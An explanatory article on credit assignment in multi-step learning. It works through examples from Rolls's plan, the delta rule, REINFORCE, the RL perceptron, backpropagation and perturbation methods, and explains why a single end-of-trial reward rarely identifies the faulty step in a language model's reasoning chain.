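# Credit assignment in multi-step reasoning: why a final reward rarely shows which step failed, and how self-monitoring helps

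## A chain of steps and one reward at the end

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part or step of a system contributed to a success or failure. It arises whenever a task takes many steps and feedback comes only after the last one, as in a game of chess or a long calculation. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience study it because a learner that cannot tell its good steps from its bad ones has no basis for deciding what to change.

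In *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2020) gives the example of a plan with several steps: if A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C can do Z. If the plan is tried and Z does not happen, the planner cannot tell from that alone which step failed. A may never have done X, B may not have responded, or B may have done Y and C still could not do Z.

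The planner could change steps at random and try again. With five options for each of the three steps, there are 125 possible plans, 124 of them untried. If the planner knew that only B's step had gone wrong, there would be four alternatives to try.

Rolls describes an easier method, which is to think back over the plan and use what one knows about the situation and its probabilities to guess that B did not do Y. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A certainly did X, B does Y with probability 0.8, and C manages Z with probability 0.95 if B has done Y and never otherwise. The plan then succeeds 76% of the time and fails 24%. B's failure to do Y accounts for 20 of those 24 percentage points, and C's failure after B has done Y accounts for the other 4. After a failure, the odds are therefore five to one that B did not do Y.

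The guess depends on knowing the probabilities, which the failure itself does not reveal. Without them, the planner is back to three possible causes. The plan may also have been sensible, since with these numbers a sensible plan still fails about one time in four. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the main difficulties of credit assignment, because noisy and delayed feedback makes it hard to separate lucky outcomes from well-chosen actions.

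The "faulty step" in a chain is the step where the reasoning first went wrong. If B never did Y, then C's failure to do Z is a consequence of the fault and not a second one. Rolls also stresses that the plan is one-off, a particular string of steps for a single occasion, much as a sentence is a particular string of words. There is no series of repetitions over which to average out bad luck. (Rolls goes on to link this kind of looking back to consciousness, which is a separate claim.)

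### Credit across parts and credit across time

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the credit assignment problem its classic statement in 1961. Chess and checkers have a definite criterion of success, but, in a line that Pignatelli and colleagues quote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among those decisions. He answered that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works in special cases, where the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that machines whose decisions are that independent are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

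Minsky had in mind the failure of an early program by Richard Friedberg, which tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the system strengthened each of its instructions individually, in its own location. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because a program works when a group of instructions act together, and rewarding them one at a time mostly rewards the wrong thing.

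Pignatelli and colleagues collect six later versions of Minsky's question and find that they share the same informal idea, but the exact mathematical definition of credit is still unsettled.

The problem has two forms. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines structural credit assignment as dividing the credit for one action among the many internal components that helped produce it. Temporal credit assignment divides the credit for the outcome of a sequence of actions among those actions. Some authors call the structural form "spatial".

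Chess is the usual example of the temporal form. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes a player who gets no feedback until the game is over, when a win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The final move did not win the game by itself, and the reward does not show how much it contributed compared with the forty moves before it. Assuming that the most recent actions matter most does not solve the problem. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent makes a series of choices, but the first choice alone determines whether it receives a reward. The later choices deserve no credit, even though they are closer to the reward.

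The two forms can turn into each other. One standard training method for networks that run over time copies the network for every time step and treats the copies as successive parts of one larger network. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes this as reducing the temporal problem to the spatial one. The distinction therefore depends partly on how one chooses to draw the system, though it remains useful for asking what information is available at each step.

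### Networks and language models

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, which engineers call neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons sit in layers. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, write a network with a single layer as

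r = f(Ws)

where s is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights, f is the fixed function and r is the list of outputs. A multilayer network feeds the outputs of one such layer into the next. The layers between input and output are hidden layers: a training example specifies what the last layer should produce, but gives no correct values for the layers in between. A forward pass is one trip of activity through all the layers, from input to output.

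A network learns by changing its weights. The simplest guide is an error signal, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. The gradient of the error lists how fast the total error would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly. Changing all the weights by a small amount in the direction opposite to the gradient reduces the error. Ananthaswamy, in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, describes this procedure as apportioning blame to each of a model's parameters and then adjusting each one ever so slightly. A gradient therefore already answers the structural problem. Computing it is the hard part, and in multilayer networks the usual method is backpropagation, which carries the output error back through the layers.

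A language model is a large network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. For reasoning models, a program often sets the reward by checking the final answer, either by comparing it with a known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. In *RAPID* (2025), a training method for small language models, the reward comes once the output is complete and can be as simple as a yes or no for the final answer. This is an end-of-trial reward, a single score given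 after the last step, with no scores for the earlier steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while hard competition problems can take more than 30,000. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on one American mathematics competition, and each attempt received only one verdict.

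There is a standard way to write this down. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the state sₜ at step t is the prompt together with the tokens so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the reward R comes only when the text ends. The value of a state is the reward to expect from there on:

V(sₜ) = E[R | sₜ]

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(sₜ) is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from sₜ. Every prefix, meaning the part of a chain up to a given step, therefore has a value, even though nobody observes it directly.

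*RAPID* also uses a coarser description, in which the prompt is the starting state and the entire output is one action. This removes temporal credit assignment from the mathematics, since there is only one decision to credit. The practical difficulty remains, because a chain may contain one bad line among two hundred good ones, and a single-action description cannot represent that.

### A target answer and a reward

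An error signal requires a target, which is the correct output, while a reward requires only a judgement of how good the actual output was. Suppose a network outputs (3, 5) and the target is (4, 5). The error is (+1, 0), which means the first number should go up by one and the second should stay the same. If the network instead receives only a reward, equal to minus the sum of the two numbers' distances from their targets, that reward is −1. It would also be −1 if the target were (2, 5), (3, 6), (3, 4) or many other points, such as (3.5, 5.5). The reward shows how far off the output was, but not which number was wrong or in which direction.

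According to Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a learner that receives only evaluations is defined by its need to experiment. It must actively try alternatives, compare the resulting evaluations and select the better ones. This takes a few trials with two outputs but can take a great many with thousands of outputs or steps.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the same comparison for programs that language models write. A pass/fail test yields a single bit, which doesn't show where the program went wrong or why. A model that trains on existing correct programs sees the right token at every position. If the model chooses among 65,536 possible tokens, each target token can carry up to 16 bits, so a worked solution of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 16,000 bits, compared with one bit from the test. The real figure is far lower because most tokens in a program are easy to predict from the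 ones before. The paper concludes that a pass/fail reward works more as a filter on finished outputs than as a way to teach correct intermediate steps.

A one-bit reward for the final answer cannot identify the faulty step in the attempt that earned it, but training on such rewards can still teach a model. Zhang's survey credits this kind of training with the long, capable chains of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. These rewards are also practical, because an answer is often easy to check even when nobody has written a full solution for the model to copy.

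A target answer tells a learner more than a reward does about what the final output should have been, but it doesn't identify the failed step either. In the A-B-C plan, the planner knows the result should have been Z but still doesn't know which earlier steps to change.

### Two meanings of a single pass

A single pass is one run through the steps from first to last, without going back to check or revise. For a language model, the term can describe two quite different situations.

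In some cases, all the steps happen inside one forward pass. For example, a model might be asked to name, in one word, the currency of the country whose capital is Lima. The natural intermediate step is to identify Peru, but the model never writes "Peru". If it works out the country at all, it does so as a pattern of activity in its hidden layers. Reasoning that happens in a network's internal activity, without being written down, is called latent reasoning. Researchers can record this activity, but the recording is a long list of numbers with no labels to mark where one step ends and the next begins. Rolls (2020), writing about trained multilayer networks in general, calls them "often quite impenetrable" and argues that such a network cannot itself evaluate and correct its success or failure on a particular new trial.

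In the other situation, the model writes its steps one after another and never goes back. It might write that Lima is the capital of Peru, that Peru uses the peso, and that the answer is therefore the peso. The answer is wrong (Peru uses the sol), and the end-of-trial reward is 0, as before. This time, however, a person, another program, or the same model on a second reading could examine the steps and find that the second is wrong, while the first is correct and the third follows from the second. Nobody makes this check during a single pass, but the written steps make it possible afterwards. They also allow someone to keep the first step and try a different continuation.

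The text is an incomplete record, however. The model generates each token in a separate forward pass, so a chain of 23,000 tokens involves thousands of small stretches of latent reasoning that the text omits. Zhang also points out that feeding a written prefix back into a model is not the same as resuming the run from its exact internal state, and that hidden state can affect what comes next.

Zhang shows how much this could matter with an extreme case in which a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions a system takes, the visible text beforehand is always identical, and the reward is always 1. These observations fit equally well with the first action raising the expected reward by 0.5 compared with the second, or lowering it by 0.5. Reading the text, actions and rewards can't settle which is true, because they never include what the other action would have earned from the same hidden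 state. The example is artificial, and a reader can spot a wrong claim about the Peruvian currency without knowing the hidden state. Measuring how much that claim changed the outcome is a different task, and it can require more than the text.

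## Learning in a one-layer network

In a one-layer network, every weight connects an input directly to an output. If an output is wrong, the error can only come from the weights that feed it, and each of them contributed its value times its input. This makes it easy to work out which weights caused the error, which is the structural part of credit assignment.

The classic learning rule for this case is the delta rule, which the Stanford engineers Widrow and Hoff (1960) described in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*:

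change in weight = rate × error × input

The error is the target minus the output, and the rate is a positive number that sets how large the corrections are. Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), receives the input (1, 0, 1) and simply adds up the products. Its output is 0.6. If the target is 1, the error is 0.4, and a rate of 0.5 gives these changes:

| Input | Old weight | Change | New weight |
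|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.3 |

The new output is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is the target. The second input was inactive, so its weight had no effect on the output and gets no blame. That weight might still be badly wrong, but this example contains no evidence about it. (The output lands exactly on the target only because of the chosen rate. With a rate of 0.1 it would have moved from 0.6 to 0.68.)

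The delta rule follows from the gradient of half the squared error. The slope of that quantity with respect to a weight is minus the error times the weight's input, so updating a weight requires only two numbers, the error at its output and the activity at its input. Bredenberg and Savin call a learning rule "local" if it refers only to quantities that could be available at the connection. The delta rule is local in this sense as long as the error is available at the output.

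One example still doesn't determine the right weights, since (0.9, −0.2, 0.1) would also have produced an output of 1. The delta rule split the correction equally because both active inputs had the same size, and only further examples can show whether that was right. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes the rule as basically a step-by-step version of linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum to many examples.

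Widrow and Hoff did this with Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail. An operator entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 grid of switches, read the error from a meter, and then adjusted 17 weights (one for each switch and one constant), each by enough to remove a seventeenth of the error. In one test the operator taught it to tell apart the letters T, G and F. They wrote that the procedure "requires no thought on the part of the operator". Correcting the response to one pattern could slightly disturb the response to an earlier one, so the operator had to go through the patterns repeatedly until the errors became small.

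### Replacing the target with a reward

Without a target, the unit makes a choice and receives a reward, but gets no information about the reward the other choice would have brought. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) derived a family of rules for this situation and named it REINFORCE. It is the simplest kind of policy gradient, a learning rule that makes sampled choices more likely after high reward and less likely after low reward.

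Take one unit that chooses y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise. The probability depends on the weighted sum s of the inputs through a standard S-shaped function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If choosing 1 earns r₁ on average and choosing 0 earns r₀, the expected reward is

J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀

Raising the weight wⱼ by a tiny amount raises p by p(1 − p)xⱼ times that amount. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

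∂J/∂wⱼ = (r₁ − r₀) p(1 − p) xⱼ

The unit can't compute this directly, because any one trial reveals a reward for only one of the two choices. Williams's rule uses only what the unit has:

change in wⱼ = rate × r × (y − p) × xⱼ

This works because the average change, leaving out the rate, equals the slope above. With probability p the unit chooses 1, and the change is r₁(1 − p)xⱼ. With probability 1 − p it chooses 0, and the change is −r₀ p xⱼ. The average is therefore p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)xⱼ. A single update may point the wrong way, but on average the updates raise the expected reward.

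The formula closely resembles the delta rule, with y − p in place of target minus output. A reward of 1 therefore changes the weights as if the unit's own choice had been the target, while a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

Most versions subtract a baseline b from the reward:

change in wⱼ = rate × (r − b) × (y − p) × xⱼ

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged. It contributes −b(1 − p)xⱼ with probability p and +b p xⱼ with probability 1 − p, so its average contribution is zero. This holds only if b doesn't depend on the choice the unit has just made.

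The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose choosing 1 earns 10, choosing 0 earns 9, p is 0.5, and both the input and the rate are 1. Without a baseline, the weight changes by +5 after a 1 and by −4.5 after a 0. The average change is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but the individual changes are about twenty times as large. With a baseline of 9.5, the weight changes by +0.25 after either choice. Williams points out that when rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, learning resembles a biased random walk, which can settle on the worse choice. In this example, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favor the better choice.

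The advantage, r − b, is how much better or worse an attempt did than the baseline. A common baseline is a running average of recent rewards. For language models, developers often use the average reward over a group of attempts at the same problem.

### Ten choices under one reward

For a single binary choice with one right answer, a reward is as informative as a target. If 1 fails, the answer is 0.

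With ten binary choices and a reward only when all ten are right, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. A failure rules out the one just tried but gives almost no information about any particular choice. Of the 1,023 remaining sequences, 512 differ from the failed one in the first choice and 511 agree with it. If all sequences were equally likely at the start, the failure raises the probability that the first choice was wrong from 50% to 50.05%.

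Williams gave a version of REINFORCE for this case too. The network runs for several steps, receives one reward at the end, and changes each weight by

rate × (r − b) × the sum over all steps of (y − p) × input

The method takes little computation, since each weight needs only one running total. But the factor r − b is the same for every step, so the method works by, in Williams's words, "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". It had been especially slow in simulations.

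Ten output units that choose at the same moment and share one reward pose the same credit assignment problem as one unit that chooses ten times before a single reward. Williams derived the multi-step rule by treating each time step as a separate copy of the network. A single layer makes it easy to divide credit among the weights behind one choice, but it doesn't help divide a shared reward among several choices.

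### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, worked out mathematically how a one-layer learner behaves under this kind of reward. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and a perceptron is a one-layer network that gives a yes-or-no output.) The learner, which they call the student, sees a list of D random numbers at each step and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum. A second one-layer network with fixed weights, the teacher, defines the correct answer. The student makes T decisions per episode and never sees the teacher's answers. In the basic version it receives a reward of 1 if all T decisions were correct and 0 otherwise. The update is

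w ← w + (η / (T√D)) × G × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_T x_T)

where η is the rate, G is the reward, and yₜ and xₜ are the answer and the input at step t. The rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, and simulations with the exact version showed the same qualitative behaviour.

An episode succeeds only if every answer is right, so the update after a success amounts to training on T correctly labelled examples. After a failure, G is 0 and the student doesn't change. In this version the student never strengthens a wrong decision, but its first success may take a very long time, because an untrained student gets all 13 decisions right by chance about once in 8,192 episodes.

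In the equations that Patel and colleagues derived, the speed of learning contains the factor Pᵀ⁻¹, where P is the probability of getting a single decision right and T is the number of decisions in an episode. P starts at one half, so the factor starts at 1/128 for T = 8 and 1/4,096 for T = 13. Each improvement in P makes rewards more frequent and so speeds up the next, which produces a long plateau followed by a rapid jump. By the time P reaches 0.9, the student gets all 13 decisions right in about a quarter of episodes. The plateau lengthens as T grows, and it doesn't occur in a perceptron that learns from targets.

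Longer episodes do help late in training, because each update averages over T correct examples, which reduces the noise. If the learning rate is 1 and the length of the student's weight vector stays fixed, solving the published equations gives a final accuracy of about 72% for T = 1, 88% for T = 8 and 91% for T = 13. Lowering the learning rate would have the same effect, since the final accuracy depends on the rate divided by T. In this version of the model, the best schedule starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves.

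Patel and colleagues also tried more generous rewards, such as rewarding the student when at least n of its 13 decisions are correct. With n = 10, an untrained student would earn the reward in 378 of 8,192 cases (4.6%) instead of one. Lowering n speeds up early learning but reduces final accuracy, because up to 13 − n wrong decisions can be rewarded along with the correct ones.

Another option is to penalize failure, which gives the student something to learn from immediately. A small penalty shortens the plateau. But the penalty applies to every decision in the episode, so if 12 of 13 were right, the update discourages the 12 correct ones too. When the penalty is too large, the student can get stuck performing poorly, and penalties just below that threshold slow learning. The model can also represent a bonus for getting through the first part of an episode, or a small reward for each correct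 decision, though the second requires knowing which decisions were correct.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy also appeared in a video game. Patel and colleagues trained a one-layer network to dodge projectiles in a modified version of the game Bossfight, with a reward for surviving 100 time steps. Networks trained with one life learned slowly but eventually outperformed those trained with four. A deeper network playing Pong also learned more slowly when it had to survive longer, though training ended before its final accuracy was clear.

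The model is simpler than a real chain of reasoning in that the student's decisions don't affect what it sees next, so an early mistake never causes a later one. In the A-B-C plan, by contrast, C could not do Z because B had not done Y.

### Training the component tasks first

Animal trainers usually teach and reward the parts of a performance before the whole, a practice called shaping. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) extended the RL perceptron to study why this helps. Their learner has several component tasks, each with its own RL perceptron, and a combined task whose right answer depends on a weighted blend of the components' outputs. It must learn both the components and the blend. Lee and colleagues compared training on the combined task from the start with training on each component separately and then combining them.

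The time to learn one component grows roughly as 2ᵀ⁻² / (T − 2), where T is the number of decisions in an episode, so going from 8 decisions to 12 makes it almost ten times longer. Training on the combined task from the start takes longer still when the learner's initial blend of components is a poor match for the correct one, because a component that starts with little influence on the answer gets small updates, even if it matters a lot for the task. Training each component separately, with its own reward, avoids this problem. Separate training had the largest advantage when episodes were long and the initial blend was a poor match.

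Separate training also helped when Lee and colleagues added substantial random noise to the blend's updates but little to the components' updates. Learners that had trained on the components first could still succeed where the others failed. Both methods failed when the components' own updates were too noisy.

The growth with T remained exponential under both methods. Each component still had to get T decisions right to earn a reward, so training the components separately showed which component had done well but not which of its decisions were right. Gradually lengthening the episodes, as in Patel and colleagues' schedule, addresses the problem of identifying the right decisions more directly. Lee and colleagues left tasks made up of different sub-tasks in sequence for future work.

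Strictly speaking, their combined learner is no longer a one-layer network, because it has a second set of weights for the blend. The rule for updating a weight inside a component multiplies by that component's blend weight, so unlike the delta rule, it needs information from elsewhere in the network.

### Rare success and late reward

The RL perceptron's reward is both late and rare, and these two properties can have very different effects. Vastola and Rajan (2026) separated them in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, using a model of an agent that chases a target. The agent makes a series of movements, and nearly all of its reward depends on how close it ends up to the target. Its policy is linear and learns by REINFORCE. In the basic version, learning time grew exponentially with the initial distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions,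 but didn't grow with the number of time steps. The late reward added only a shorter phase in which the agent, already able to reach the target, made its path more efficient.

The movements in this model add up, so a step that is too long can make up for one that is too short, and no particular movement has to be right. Each time step also has its own weights, and the agent's movements don't affect the target. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that the result holds in all environments.

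How the steps combine into a score also matters when learning from recorded attempts. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learners that see only a final score for each attempt. If that score is the sum of the rewards from H steps, the number of attempts needed grows at most as about H⁴, provided the records cover good behaviour well enough. If the score is 1 only when every step succeeds, the number can grow as 2ᴴ. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the first figure by 16 and the second by 1,024.

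Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, found a similar result for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The model must produce N tokens, each chosen from k options, and gets a reward only if all of them are right. Leaving aside smaller factors, the number of mistakes it may make while learning is constant if it sees the correct answers, proportional to k if it makes one choice and sees only a reward, and proportional to kᴺ if it makes N choices under one reward. These are worst cases for a model that starts untrained. If the model already produces the right sequence with probability α, the number of attempts needed grows as 1/α, which is manageable unless α is tiny. Checking after every token whether the answer is right so far reduces the growth to linear in N.

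A one-layer network therefore removes the structural problem for any single choice but leaves the temporal problem, which is worst when every step must be right and success is rare at the start.

### What one layer cannot compute

One layer is also too weak for many tasks. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is greater than 0, where c is a constant. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

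- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so c ≤ 0.
- Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + c > 0.
- Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + c > 0.
- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + c is also greater than 0, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so no learning rule can find one.

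A single unit can separate its inputs only with a straight line, or with a flat boundary when there are more than two inputs. Widrow and Hoff knew this in 1960 and noted that as the number of inputs grows, a single unit can compute only a vanishingly small share of all possible functions.

A hidden layer makes exclusive-or easy to compute. One hidden unit computes "at least one input is 1", another computes "both inputs are 1", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But the delta rule can't train the two hidden units, because it uses an error for each unit and they have no targets from which to compute one. Widrow and Hoff had expected networks of their units to be no harder to train than single units.

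## Learning in a multilayer network

Hidden units have no targets because the right value for a hidden unit depends on how the rest of the network uses it. The exclusive-or network above had hidden units for "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1". Another network could compute the same function with one hidden unit for "only the first input is 1", another for "only the second input is 1", and an output unit that adds them. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden units should produce (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. The training example specifies only that the output should be 1, so it doesn't determine which pair the hidden units of a half-trained network should produce.

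The usual solution is backpropagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made widely known. The mathematics is older, and *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) cites a 1970 master's thesis from the University of Helsinki. Backpropagation calculates how the error at the output would change if a hidden unit's activity went up slightly. It uses the result in place of the hidden unit's own error, which is missing because the unit has no target.

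### Backpropagation step by step

The method relies on the chain rule from calculus. If one quantity affects another through an intermediate one, the overall rate of change is the product of the two separate rates. The method has four steps for each training example.

1. **Run the network forward.** Each layer computes its weighted sums, applies the function f and passes the results on. The software keeps the activity of every unit.
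2. **Compute the error at the output.** Each output unit gets a signal δ, which is how fast the total error would fall if the unit's weighted sum went up. For an output unit that simply adds up its inputs, and an error equal to half the squared difference from the target, δ is the target minus the output.
3. **Carry the signals back.** A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds. Its signal is therefore the sum of their signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight, times the slope of f at the hidden unit's own weighted sum a:

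   δₕ = f′(aₕ) × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Repeating this calculation gives the signals for each earlier layer, back to the first.
4. **Update the weights.** Each weight changes by rate × δ × input, where δ belongs to the unit that the connection feeds and the input is the activity the connection carried in step 1.

The last step applies the delta rule again, with δ in place of the error. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 3 and −1, and their signals are 0.2 and 0.5. If we leave out the slope, the hidden unit's signal is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Raising its activity would reduce the error at the first output slightly more than it would increase the error at the second.

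This method takes very little computation to get a gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and a batch of 1,000 examples, Dalm and colleagues put the total at about 6 billion arithmetic operations. The forward pass alone takes about 2 billion, since each of the million weights requires one multiplication and one addition per example. Computing the exact slope for every weight therefore takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass. Changing the weights one at a time and measuring each effect would take a million extra forward passes.

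The method works only if the software keeps the activities from step 1, because every weight update multiplies a signal by one of them and the slope f′ also depends on them. In the same example, the layer's inputs and outputs add 2 million stored numbers to the million weights. The stored values include each hidden unit's activity but not what that activity should have been.

### Influence and fault

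The difference matters even in a network with one hidden unit and two weights:

h = w₁x, y = w₂h, so y = w₂w₁x

Suppose the network predicts what the flour for x cakes will cost. The first weight, w₁, is the kilograms of flour per cake, the second, w₂, is the price per kilogram, and h is the amount of flour. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the network predicts 1 euro, but the flour actually costs 2 euros. Raising w₁ to 1 or raising w₂ to 4 would fix the prediction, so the error could come from either the recipe or the price.

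Backpropagation gives these results:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the output | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Push on w₂ | error × h = 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal at the hidden unit | error × w₂ = 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Push on w₁ | signal × x = 2 × 1 | 2 |

The gradient for w₁ is four times as large as the gradient for w₂. With a rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.05, and the output becomes 1.435. Training in small steps until the output is 2 gives about w₁ = 0.93 and w₂ = 2.15. These weights are close to correct if the recipe was wrong. If the price was wrong, the correct weights were 0.5 and 4, and training has mostly changed w₁, which was already right.

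The gradient is larger for w₁ because a small increase in w₁ is multiplied by 2 on its way to the output, while a small increase in w₂ is multiplied by 0.5. These multipliers depend on the units of measurement. If the network measured flour in grams instead of kilograms, w₁ would be 500 and w₂ would be 0.002, and the prediction would still be 1 euro. But the push on w₁ would now be 0.002 and the push on w₂ would be 500. With small enough steps, training would roughly double the price and leave the recipe almost unchanged, even though switching units can't change whether the recipe or the price was wrong.

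More examples of the same kind wouldn't help either, because any pair of weights whose product is 2 predicts the right cost for any number of cakes. This is fine for someone who only wants the total cost. It is also one reason backpropagation works so well in practice, since many sets of weights usually give good outputs and it only needs to find one. It becomes a problem when someone uses the intermediate value, for example to order the flour. Based on the trained network, they would order 0.93 kg per cake when the recipe needs 0.5.

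The correct value of h is enough to determine how much of the error comes from each link. If that value is 0.5, the first link has no error and the delta rule leaves w₁ unchanged. The entire error then comes from the second link, so w₂ has to become 4.

Backpropagation therefore computes influence on the error, which is how much a slight change in a weight or a unit's activity would reduce the error. A fault is a departure from what a step should have done, so finding one requires some knowledge of what the step should have done. Influence and fault can also differ in the other direction, when a badly wrong unit has very little influence. The S-shaped function from the previous section has slope p(1 − p), where p is the unit's output, so the slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. If a hidden unit's output is 0.99 when it should be near 0, backpropagation gives it about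 a twenty-fifth of the correction it would give a unit at 0.5 in the same position.

### When only a reward comes back

Backpropagation starts from the slope of the error at the output, which a reward alone doesn't provide. A network that samples its outputs from known probabilities can instead use a policy gradient, which combines the reward and the sampled choice into an output signal that can be backpropagated. Language models can learn from end-of-trial rewards this way, but this doesn't solve the temporal problem of identifying which steps led to the reward.

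Some learners can't calculate slopes inside the network at all, perhaps because the network is a physical circuit or a brain. They can still try small random changes and see whether the reward goes up. In weight perturbation, the learner runs the network once as it is and once with a small random number added to every weight. Each weight then changes by

(rate / σ²) × (fall in error) × (the random number added to that weight)

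where σ² is the variance of the random numbers, and the fall in error plays the part of a reward. If the error fell, every weight moves in the direction of its random change. If the error rose, every weight moves the opposite way.

In the flour network, suppose the learner adds or subtracts 0.01 at random for each weight. There are four equally likely cases. Ignoring very small terms, they give these estimates of the push on each weight, whose true values are 2 and 0.5:

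| Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Fall in error | Estimate for w₁ | Estimate for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.015 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The estimates average exactly 2 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂, which are the correct values. But the estimate for w₂ has the wrong sign half the time. In those cases, the change in w₁ determined whether the error rose or fell, and the estimate wrongly attributed the rise or fall to w₂.

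With two weights, the learner can average out the interference between them in only a few trials, but with 80,000, each weight's effect is mixed with the effects of 79,999 others. Hara, Katahira and Okada (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Node-perturbation Learning with Noisy Baseline*, call this kind of interference crosstalk. In their equations, crosstalk cancels out of the average update, but its square does not, so it still adds noise that harms learning.

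Node perturbation reduces the number of random changes. The learner adds a random number to the weighted sum of each unit, instead of to each weight, and changes each weight by

(rate / σ²) × (fall in error) × (the random number added to the unit) × (input)

This works because a weight affects the network only through the sum at its unit, and changing the weight changes that sum in proportion to the weight's input. The final multiplication is the same as in step 4 of backpropagation, so the learner has to store the inputs here too. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, node perturbation needs 1,000 random numbers, while weight perturbation needs a million.

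### How quickly the noise grows

To measure how this noise affects learning, Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, derived exact learning curves for a linear network with N inputs and M outputs. Each example used new random inputs, and a second network with fixed weights supplied the targets. The trained network has no hidden layer, so the direct gradient is just the delta rule, but the comparison isolates what a learner loses when it receives a single number instead of the full error.

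Each method has a maximum learning rate, above which the error grows, and learns fastest at half that rate. The table gives the formulas and the number of examples each method needs, at its fastest rate, to remove about 63% of the removable error in a network the size of the one Werfel and colleagues simulated (N = 20, M = 25).

| Method | Random numbers per example | Largest learning rate | Examples needed |
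|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | none | 2 / (N + 2) | about 22 |
| Node perturbation | M | 2 / ((M + 2)(N + 2)) | about 590 |
| Weight perturbation | MN | 2 / ((MN + 2)(N + 2)) | about 11,000 |

In larger networks, node perturbation is slower than the direct gradient by a factor of about M, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a further factor of about N. A weight perturbation update is the true gradient plus noise typically √(MN) times as large, or about 22 times for this network, so averaging the noise down to the size of the gradient takes about MN samples. Changing one weight at a time wouldn't help. Each trial would be more informative, but the learner would need a separate trial for every weight.

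The perturbation methods also leave a small residual error, because the learner keeps adding noise even when the weights are nearly right. Smaller perturbations reduce this error.

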